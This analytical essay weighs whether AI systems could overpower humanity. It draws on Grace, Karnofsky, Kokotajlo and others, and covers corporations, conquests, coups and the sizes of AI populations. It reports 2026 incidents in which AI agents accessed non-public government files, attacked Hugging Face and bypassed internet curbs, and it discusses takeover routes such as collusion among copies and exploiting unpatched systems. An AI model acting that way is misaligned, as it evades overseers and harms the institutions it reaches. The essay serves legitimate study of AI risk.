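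Long tasks still seem to need people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the company's successful 4–8 hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. On those tasks, a person and an agent together did what the agent might not have done alone. The figure doesn't measure how much help the agents needed, and it implies that they finished many tasks of that length without any. AI research may be where chess was around 2000, but nobody knows whether people will remain useful in research for as long as they did in chess.

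### Who has the best tools

The rising baseline depends on people using the best software available, and most organisations do not use it. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

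Counting users can also exaggerate how much people rely on a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI's full effects to take decades, as electricity's did. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity, because factories had to change their layout and train workers differently before they could benefit.

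Having a tool doesn't guarantee that it works. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment. Caution about such failures is sensible, but hospitals and other important institutions may be among the last to get better software as a result.

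How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every *D* months and that an organisation uses tools *L* months behind the best. The best systems are then ahead of its tools by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

For an organisation that adopts tools two years late, the newest tools are 2 times as capable as its own if ability doubles every two years, 4 times if it doubles every year and 64 times if it doubles every four months. The organisation could therefore keep adopting tools with the same delay and still fall further behind if progress sped up.

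*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is little evidence about AI. This is a fair reply to the claim that slow adoption makes AI ordinary, but Grace's comparison is about institutions, so a tool adds nothing to the human side if nobody uses it.

However, the average firm may be a poor guide to how well people can defend themselves, because a few specialists can protect many others, as when a security company checks software that millions of people use. The developer of a dangerous agent would also normally have systems as capable as the agent itself. Slow adoption would limit how many important jobs people had given to AI systems. Slow adoption is most worrying where every organisation has to protect itself and one failure is enough to cause a disaster.

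### Whether defences keep up

In a 2022 reply to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argued that it doesn't matter very much whether a somewhat superhuman system could overpower humanity, because people will keep building more capable systems and one of them will eventually be able to. Some things people want, such as preventing all diseases, are extremely difficult. Competition also makes tasks harder. If one party uses AI to place election advertisements, the other needs a better system to win.

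Jenner and Treutlein think this leads to danger because a system that can do what all of humanity can't must find strategies that people have not found. Many such strategies involve gathering resources or manipulating people. It should be possible to build a system that avoids them, but they say nobody yet knows how to do this for sufficiently difficult goals. They also doubt that people could safely stop at some moderate level of AI. They think taking over the world is probably easier than preventing every later system from doing so, so systems too weak to be dangerous might also be unable to provide lasting protection.

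Jenner and Treutlein also don't think that avoiding agents solves the problem. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, can reliably achieve goals together with people who carry out the plans it suggests. They therefore count the combination as goal-directed and apply their argument to it. This is reasonable if people follow plans they don't understand. But people who understand a plan can reject it, even if an agent would have carried it out. This protection weakens as plans become harder to check. Gwern passes on a related worry that a tool's summary of its plan might leave out the disadvantage people would care about most.

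A commenter replied that Jenner and Treutlein were holding the rest of the world fixed. Some possible AI system could take over the world of 2022, but by the time anyone builds it, people will have had more practice at controlling AI and may have other AI systems to help them. The commenter compared this to soldiers, whom modern weapons have made far more powerful. A small modern force could probably have defeated the Inca Empire even more easily than the 168 Spaniards who began its conquest, but no single soldier can take over even a small city today, because everyone else has modern weapons too.

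The analogy shows that growing individual power doesn't have to end in one individual's victory. It works less well if weapons improve so fast that one side has them years before the other. Jenner and Treutlein replied similarly that they expected AI to progress much faster than people's ability to deal with it. They therefore thought most of the hope lay in using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and nobody yet knew how well that would work. The commenter was sceptical of a takeoff lasting less than six months, but also worried that society might adapt too slowly even with several years of clear warning.

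They also discussed how people could lose control without a takeover. Jenner and Treutlein imagined people who still owned the whole economy on paper but found it harder and harder to get what they wanted. The commenter pointed out that companies already use clever marketing to trick people into buying bad products, yet people are still much better off than in the Stone Age. Jenner and Treutlein answered that this might be true only up to a point, after which more skilful marketing would do more harm than good. Even with better tools, people might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

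Another reader questioned whether "ever more capable systems" must eventually lead to catastrophe. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 63%, but if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Defences therefore have to improve faster than the threats, but they don't have to become perfect by a particular date.

### Agents on the human side

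Grace wrote about people with non-agentic tools, but much of the best software is now agentic. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that some companies write very little code by hand and that software engineers prefer to use agents such as Claude Code. If the comparison leaves out agents, the human side loses some of its best tools and its baseline rises more slowly. If it counts every agent that a person owns, the human side by definition includes all of the world's AI, even systems that might turn against their owners.

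It makes more sense to count an agent on the human side to the extent that people can get it to do what they want, and would notice and stop it if it did something else. But the objection then depends on an earlier claim in the argument Grace was criticising, that AI systems will probably have bad goals. If most agents have bad goals, people cannot rely on them as tools. If only a few do, the rest could help contain them, unless the agents cooperate with one another against people.

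People can still make some use of agents that they don't trust. A mathematician doesn't need to know an agent's motives if a computer can check its proof, and engineers can confirm a security flaw that an agent has found. Drexler would also have separately built systems criticise one another's proposals. Strategic advice is much harder to check because people may not know for years whether it was good, so an untrustworthy agent would be least useful there. An agent acting for itself could follow its strategy without first convincing anyone that it was sound.

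## Companies, states and markets as opponents

Some groups of people can already do things no individual can. A large company, for instance, has goals that differ from most people's and tries to gain influence, which is roughly what people fear from superhuman AI. But companies have not taken over the world, and Grace thinks anyone arguing that AI is a risk should be able to explain why not.

### Replacing "AI" with "corporation"

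Grace tests the basic argument for AI risk by rewriting it so that it is about corporations. It then runs roughly as follows:

1. Any given corporation is likely to pursue goals, because this is profitable.
2. Its goals will probably be terrible for people, because goals that match human values are hard to find and hard to give to a corporation.
3. Corporations will probably take control of the future, because they are far more intelligent than the average human.

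A few details, such as the claims about machine learning, do not carry over to companies, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them. She accepts that the version about companies identifies real problems. A company that cared only about revenue might be useful for a while and then harm society once it was powerful enough. But people do not generally expect companies to cause human extinction, so an argument that seems to prove they will must be missing something.

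Grace suggests two possible reasons why companies have not taken over. They are made of humans, who can restrain them to some extent, and they may not be smart or coherent enough. If either reason is right, the argument about AI has to mention it and show that AI systems are different.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang drew a stronger conclusion from the same comparison. He argued in BuzzFeed that when Silicon Valley imagined a ruthless superintelligence, it was really picturing its own unchecked capitalism. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and AI systems might both pursue narrow goals relentlessly. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this. He denied, however, that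 the resemblance shows AI to be harmless, just as fusion power isn't impossible because its power plants would resemble stars.

Some of Alexander's readers thought Chiang meant only to criticise capitalism. Whatever Chiang meant, Grace avoids the mistake in her test, because she concludes only that the argument about AI is incomplete.

### Whether companies are intelligent enough

Soares answered the corporation test in the tweet where he mentioned ribosomes. He said that people cannot combine into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, he would want someone to give those corporations good values. He therefore accepts the rewritten argument's reasoning but rejects its assumption about how capable companies are.

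Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives one reason somemight reject that assumption. A company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have chosen its best player, but it would not have played far above that player's level. Boeing, by contrast, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. The article suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go, so a company may be superhuman at engineering and still plan no better than its cleverest employee, and often worse.

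Adding employees to a company does not make any of them think faster. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, companies come closest to collective superintelligence but fall well short of it.

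Nobody can test the claim about the physicists. A real company could try to hire an Einstein, but it would have to recognise him. Einstein was examining patent applications at the Swiss patent office when he published special relativity.

Groups look more capable in experiments. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews studies in which groups mostly beat individuals at tasks such as mazes, word puzzles and guessing weights. In one from 1932, groups of four solved logic problems much more often than people working alone. Nobody solved the last two problems, but most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Groups may therefore be good at catching errors even when they can't find the answer. But adding people can soon stop helping. In a 1952 experiment with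 games like twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. The puzzles in these experiments also had answers that people could check, unlike most questions of corporate strategy.

Arbital's article also holds companies to a stricter standard, which it calls instrumental efficiency. A system is instrumentally efficient, relative to people, if nobody can point to a better way for it to achieve its goals. One reader of AI Impacts' article compared this to a strong player facing a modern chess program, who should assume that the program's move is good even if it looks like a mistake. People don't have to assume the same about a company's decisions. For example, a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires a chief executive who investors had long thought was doing badly.

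This shows that companies fall well short of an ideal planner, but so would Grace's somewhat superhuman AI. If only an efficient system could take over the world, a machine slightly better than the best person would be no more of a threat than a company. Conquerors have made obvious mistakes, so efficiency can't be necessary for gaining great power.

Another possible difference is self-improvement. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* proposes counting an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. It reports that Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seemed to think organisations should not count as intelligences because they are less versatile than people. If they do count, some have been improving their own intelligence for decades. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the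 writer Ramez Naam on Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, then use the more powerful computers made with those chips to design still faster ones. The result has been steady growth rather than an explosion.

Arbital answers that a company can do little to improve its most important component, its employees' brains. When companies try to improve their own decision-making, they often end up with more bureaucracy. An AI system might be able to rewrite its own basic algorithms. This is a real difference, but Intel's history shows that a feedback loop can run for decades at a manageable speed when part of it remains slow. How much of the loop AI can take over from people therefore matters more than whether there is a loop.

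### What keeps companies in check

Jenner and Treutlein's reply to the corporation test depends more on size than on intelligence. A company contains only a small part of humanity. Even Walmart, the largest private employer, has only about 2.1 million employees, less than 0.03% of the world's population. A company's employees also share only some of its aims and spend a lot of effort on coordination. Jenner and Treutlein see no clear way for such a group to become more powerful than everybody else. They do think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but much more slowly than AI could.

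Arbital notes that any company also has to deal with rivals of its own size, larger alliances, governments, the public and trading partners, all made up of people who think as fast as its own managers. The law can punish those managers personally. If a company could benefit from the murder of a rival's chief executive, whoever arranged it would risk prison and receive only a small part of the benefit. Even the directors of a tobacco company, whose products kill customers, would object to a plan that would also kill them.

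These checks have sometimes worked very slowly. The English East India Company gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765, and went on to conquer much of India with an army of mainly Indian soldiers. The British Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, but the Crown did not take over its territories until 1858. Grace says that organised groups of people can keep the problems with companies under control, "for some definition of 'under control'", but people in Bengal might not have described the company that way.

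The corporation test is therefore evidence against the argument as Grace set it out, in which AI gains power because it is more intelligent than the average human. Companies meet that condition and have not taken over. The test does not rule out a version which adds that AI systems could grow to rival humanity in size, act faster than institutions could respond, and manage without people who might refuse to help. Anyone who adds this has to show that the systems would have these advantages, because a somewhat superhuman AI would not have them automatically.

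AI could also weaken the restraints on companies themselves. An employee can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to the police. If a company replaced most of its staff with AI agents, far fewer people would be in a position to do any of these things. The good behaviour of today's companies is therefore weaker evidence that such a company would behave well.

### How markets pool knowledge

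The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) how a market can use knowledge that no single person or company has. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. The higher price is enough to make manufacturers all over the world use less, even though hardly any of them know what happened.

Much of the knowledge that markets draw on is local and soon out of date, such as which ship has spare room this week. An AI system that had read every book would not have it, and neither would a government planner. But the system could look at prices like anyone else, so it would benefit from that knowledge without collecting it.

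Financial markets pool knowledge especially well because anyone who notices that a price is wrong can make money by trading on it, which moves the price towards the right level. But people who notice a mistake within a company may have good reason to keep quiet. Overcoming Bias' *How Group Minds Differ* says formal organisations are prone to yes-men and to employees who don't pass bad news to their superiors. It recommends prediction markets, in which people bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Arbital's article says very few companies use them, perhaps because the predictions embarrass overconfident managers.

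In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asks when one person can reasonably expect to know better than a whole civilization. His answer depends on what happens when someone notices an error. If a large company's shares were clearly too cheap, traders would buy them until they were not, so an outsider should not expect to find such a mistake. But houses in a city can stay overpriced because it is hard to bet against them. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable, meaning that a person can sometimes see the mistake but can't profit from it.

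Yudkowsky's third idea, adequacy, is about whether a society makes the available improvements that need little money or effort. It may fail because decision-makers don't benefit from better decisions, because those who know the answer can't convince those who need it, or because many people would have to change at the same time. Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan had cost the country trillions of dollars by keeping its monetary policy too tight. The bank's leaders did not lose money by being wrong, and nobody else could make money by correcting them. On a smaller scale, he treated his wife's severe winter depression by filling their home with far more light than doctors usually prescribe. It seemed to work, although he had found no study that tested so much light.

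Yudkowsky chose these examples himself, and one patient's result is weak evidence about a treatment. But his general point applies to comparing AI with civilization. A somewhat superhuman AI would have trouble getting rich from widely traded shares, because it would be competing with every other trader and their software. It might do much better where people already know about a problem and have failed to act. For example, in May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed the fix.

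Bostrom's civilization baseline includes humanity's ability to write a security fix and install it everywhere, but an attacker only has to beat the defenses people have actually put in place. Humanity's collective power is therefore a weaker objection to claims that AI could successfully attack poorly maintained systems than to claims that it could invent new technology.

Markets are an odd opponent because sellers will usually deal with anyone who can pay. An AI system with money, or with a person willing to act for it, could hire workers and buy equipment from the civilization it was trying to overpower.

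### Small forces against large empires

Comparing AI with all of humanity assumes that humanity would be on one side. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three European conquests to question this assumption. He was responding to a claim he had heard from Grace and others that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined.

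| Commander | Typical or initial force | Target | Local conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 men | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Resentment of Aztec rule; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | The Inca Empire, which was larger still | Civil war; an epidemic |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Local conflicts, but no epidemic |

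Cortés entered the Aztec capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then had to leave to fight a Spanish force, twice the size of his own, that had come to arrest him. He defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital with heavy losses, but he returned in 1521 and took the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so at most about 1% of his army was Spanish.

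Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors won partly because experience had made them better at strategy and diplomacy. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast. Kokotajlo does not think better weapons explain their victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than Afonso did.

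If Kokotajlo is right, a modest advantage in software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda might be enough for an AI system to take over. The system might not even have to fight humanity directly. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people in which the group with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become that group's real rulers.

Readers objected that disease was responsible for much of the Spaniards' success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital after the Spaniards had fled, and it killed many of the city's soldiers and leaders, including the new emperor, before they returned. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this limit after reading three long books on the subject. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall gives great weight to disease and to disunity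 among native peoples, and also mentions the Spaniards' steel weapons.

Afonso's success is the best evidence that a small force can win without an epidemic. But it is also the least like a takeover, because he captured trading ports and not the empires behind them. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Portuguese without control of the entrance to the Red Sea.

Kokotajlo says he did not select unusual successes, because the conquerors of this period had few failures, but some of those failures were severe. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four got back to Spanish territory. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

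Political organisation may explain part of the difference. The Spaniards could capture the ruler of the Aztec or Inca empire and give orders from its capital. The Maya had many rulers, so capturing one did not give the Spaniards control of the rest. The modern world is more like the Maya in this respect, because no president or chief executive can order all of humanity to surrender. But it is more centralised in other ways. For instance, thousands of organisations may rely on one cloud computing company, and an attacker who controlled that company could threaten all of them.

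Cortés's local allies are a more worrying example for anyone who expects humanity to unite. They joined him to defeat an existing enemy, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Companies and states also have rivals, and each might accept help from a powerful AI system if it feared that its rivals would. Knowing this history might make people more careful, but they would still have that reason to accept.

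Kokotajlo's explanation also partly supports Grace. If the conquerors won because they had learned from earlier expeditions, they won through accumulated culture rather than individual brilliance. An AI system could read about those expeditions, but it would have no experience of conquering anything. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. That is possible, but his three cases can't show it, because he does not claim that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they defeated.

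### Why coups often fail

The commenter who replied to Jenner and Treutlein by comparing AI systems with soldiers considered a military coup the nearest thing to one soldier taking over a country. But a coup's leader has to persuade much of the army to help or at least stay out of the way, and most soldiers would rather serve their country than seize it. Plotters also have trouble trusting one another, since each has already shown a willingness to break promises.

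A simple calculation shows how hard it is to keep a large plot secret. If each of *n* plotters has a probability *p* of informing on the others, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each plotter independently has a 5% chance of revealing the secret, ten plotters have about a 60% chance of keeping it, while a hundred have about a 0.6% chance. A small group is more likely to stay secret, but it may be too weak to win.

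The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Their count leaves out plots that collapsed before anyone acted, so the failure rate for all plots is higher. Still, the successful coups show that a minority can take control of a state if enough people obey whoever seems to be in charge.

The calculation could be very different for AI systems, because copies of one system would not decide independently. If they all made the same choice, a thousand copies would have the same chance of keeping a secret as one copy, 95% in this example. This could also help the defenders, because a developer who tested one copy would learn how the others were likely to behave. Jenner and Treutlein thought that AI systems would probably start to collude at some point. The commenter thought coordination would be hard, especially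 in secret, and was unsure whether making AI systems more cooperative would reduce or increase the danger.

### How quickly institutions responded in 2026

Even if nearly everyone would oppose a takeover, they couldn't act until someone noticed it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

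The total was 84 days. In that time, a system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do 23 years of thinking. That might be enough for a plan that needed only stolen passwords, but not for one that needed a new factory.

Companies acted faster once they knew about a problem. OpenAI took about a week to trace July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face to its own agents. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

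According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent got around a restriction on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. By this account, OpenAI took at most five days to announce the broader pause. But the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which case the response took much longer.

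Official inquiries were generally slower. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation about two months after the attack. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). That inquiry had been under way for weeks and, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry can lead to fines or new rules, but it does not stop a system that is already running.

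The pauses didn't require humanity to agree on anything, because OpenAI and Anthropic could each stop their own systems. This is a considerable advantage for the human side as long as a dangerous system runs only on its developer's computers. If the system copied itself elsewhere, the owner of every computer it reached would have to find and remove it, and one owner who was careless or making money from it could leave it running.

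## AI systems as a population rather than a single mind

One reply to Grace is that AI would indeed be up against humanity as a whole, but that the AI side would be a society too. A developer that has trained one system can run many copies of it. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work), points out that chimpanzees lost out to millions of humans with a shared culture, not to any single clever human. The essay predicts that people will copy a trained AGI many times to get more work done, and will let the copies share what they learn.

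In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated how large a population of AI systems might be. He thinks vastly superhuman AI could overpower people with new weapons and better plans, but he wanted an argument that didn't depend on such AI, so the systems in his main example have roughly human abilities. He assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would want to for later essays.

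### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's argument depends on the difference between the enormous amount of computation needed to train an AI system and the much smaller amount needed to run it. When training ends, the developer still has the computers and can use them to run many copies of the system at once.

He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. The calculation goes as follows:

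1. Training the first system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second.
3. The computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. It could equally run about 300 million copies for one year.

In general, if training takes *T* FLOP and one copy needs *r* FLOP a second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

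$$N = \frac{T}{r \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}}$$

where the last number is the seconds in a year. Karnofsky calculated that this population would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion.

The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had. Karnofsky thought their number might quickly reach billions.

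He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, which was early by Cotra's estimates. He also assumed a running cost one tenth of her central figure, and changing only that assumption to match hers would cut the population to about 30 million. But he says that her central assumptions together would give more copies than his, presumably because they also make training much more expensive.

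Karnofsky later assumed more capable copies. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that the whole case for concern works even if AI is only as capable as the most capable humans, because developers can copy it. That level of capability is just below what Grace means by superhuman AI, so his reply answers her objection without assuming a much smarter AI.

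### Repeating the calculation with recent figures

Cotra's report is now several years old. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (February 2026) praises much of its reasoning but no longer finds the report's central date, in the 2050s, plausible, partly because Cotra underestimated how fast developers' effective computing power would grow.

Karnofsky noted that if human-level AI took longer to arrive, there would be more hardware to run it on. An earlier arrival would therefore make his AI population smaller, though it would be bad news in most ways. If training took only 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of what he assumed, and each copy still needed the same compute to run, the training hardware could run only about 300,000 copies for a year.

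Nobody can repeat the calculation exactly, because no existing system can do everything a remote worker can, so *T* is unknown. Developers also rarely publish the training or running costs of their newest models. What outsiders can estimate is how many workers' worth of thinking a developer's existing computers could do. The research group Epoch AI tried this for OpenAI in 2025, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. It estimated that the computers OpenAI used for running its models could do about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day, enough for its GPT-5 model to produce roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of workers this represents depends on what counts as a day's work:

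| What one worker needs | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, an estimate for the human brain | About 100,000 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, Karnofsky's figure | About 1.2 million |
| 0.8–8 million tokens a day, based on what GPT-5 used for software tasks | 2.4–24 million |
| 240,000 tokens a day, based on how fast people think in words | About 80 million |

Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods to estimate that there are about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Seven million is more than three times Walmart's workforce but about 0.14% of the world's working-age population. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already do.

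Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If its capacity kept quadrupling every year and each AI worker needed the same amount of computing power, 7 million workers would become about 450 million in three years.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises a newer estimate by Jason Li (October 2026). He calculated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so in hours alone the 33–171 million would equal 140–720 million people working 40 hours a week, or 3–14% of the working-age population. That is close to Karnofsky's 5–10%, and nine years earlier than he assumed. But Li's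 agents would belong to many companies rather than a single developer and, unlike Karnofsky's copies, could not do every remote job.

### When numbers combine with speed

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a smaller but more capable population in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. This is well beyond Grace's superhuman AI. Amodei thinks that if this country chose to take over the world, it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding.

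Amodei is less consistent about the other numbers. His definition of powerful AI refers to "millions" of copies working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Later he says AI can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but in the same sentence he says the country can take only ten actions for each of ours. The lower figure might allow for time spent waiting for the physical world, though he doesn't say so.

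These differences matter because making workers faster avoids the parallelisation penalty that comes with adding more of them. The table below compares several populations against 5 billion people, assuming that everyone is equally able, nobody waits for anything physical, and the penalty is the same on both sides.

| AI population | Share of human output with no penalty (λ = 1) | With a severe penalty (λ = 0.5) |
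|---|---|---|
| 7 million at human speed | 0.14% | 4% |
| 300 million at human speed | 6% | 24% |
| 50 million at 10 times human speed | 10% | 100% |
| 50 million at 100 times human speed | 100% | 1,000% |

If large groups of people waste most of their effort, Amodei's country would match everyone else with a hundredth of the population because its inhabitants work faster, even if they were no more able than humans. Karnofsky's copies would not, because they are numerous but no faster than humans. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for billions of workers.

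The table also counts people as if everyone worked on one problem, although most are busy growing food, raising children and doing other jobs unrelated to fields such as AI research. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI developers at about 10,000, and 7 million digital workers would outnumber them 700 to one. An AI population could therefore dominate a single field while still tiny compared with humanity.

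### Whether copies would coordinate better than employees

Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, and merged monopolies can charge each other efficient prices. Companies stop growing partly because a large staff brings coordination failures. Employees have their own interests, so managers have to monitor them, and workers may hide information or compete for promotion. Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that a company of AI copies might largely escape this limit, because copies that all wanted what the chief executive wanted could ask one another for the truth. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run a whole economy.

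A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each worker produces *a* and that every pair of workers loses *c* through coordination. The total output of *N* workers is

$$aN - c\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

If each of a company's *N* workers produces *a* and each pair of workers loses *c* of that output, an extra worker adds roughly *a* − *cN*, so the company should stop growing when *N* reaches *a*/*c*. If each pair loses one ten-thousandth of what a worker produces, the limit is 10,000 workers. If shared goals removed 90% of the loss, the limit would rise to 100,000, and if they removed 99%, to a million.

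The share of the loss that comes from conflicting goals therefore matters. The AI researcher Rohin Shah told Dai that he had struggled in large companies because the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily, not because he wanted something different. Copies of an AI would have the same problem if each knew about only part of the work. Dai suggested organising them into divisions that worked almost like separate companies. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests were the bigger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

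Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* is more optimistic. It predicts that a company of AI systems will look from outside like a unified intelligence that spreads ideas instantly and keeps everything that millions of copies have learned. But somebody still has to read what the copies write. If a million copies each wrote only 100 words a day, a reader who took in words 100 times as fast as people think them would need almost two days to read one day's output. The copies would have to summarise and leave things out, as human organisations do.

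Even a modest advantage could be decisive if the parallelisation penalty is severe. If λ is 0.5 for people and 0.6 for copies, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would produce about 1.7 times as much as 5 billion people, despite being outnumbered 17 to one. As before, this applies the formula far beyond the data behind it. Dai mentioned that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predictions like his.

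Dai was mainly thinking of copies that serve one person or a small group, so his argument suggests a government or company could become extremely powerful without any AI system rebelling. The same advantage would help copies with goals of their own. One of Dai's readers quoted a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom says that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts could more easily pursue secret long-term plans, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

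### How much of the work would go towards taking power

Grace objects that the basic argument leaves out how much of the world's thinking AI systems will do, and when, though she does not deny that they might eventually do most of it. All the world's AI systems together probably couldn't take over if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilizations. Where the amount of AI labour will fall between these extremes is an empirical question.

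Developers and customers pay for computing time because they want particular work done, which may limit how much of it AI systems use for their own purposes. If much of that work involves no goals, and most of the rest goes to tasks that people set, the part left for gaining power might be very small. Grace also thinks that if AI does only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking for decades, people will have a long time to learn how to control it.

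Even a small share of the AI population's effort could be a lot of work. If Karnofsky's 300 million copies spent 1% of their effort on taking power, that would equal 3 million people working full-time. With Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers, it would equal 70,000, roughly half as many people as the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. But 1% of every copy's time is much less useful than the full-time work of a dedicated team. Each copy would have to do its share without its owner noticing, then pass the results to other copies it might not be allowed to contact.

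One critic of Karnofsky doubted that developers could put so many copies to work. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have to decide what each should do and who should supervise whom. A million drones watching a city might be manageable, but even a thousand office workers need careful organisation to stay out of each other's way. Turning research into products also takes time, since companies have to build prototypes, run clinical trials and get approval from regulators. The critic conceded that AI systems could supervise each other and that companies would have years to prepare.

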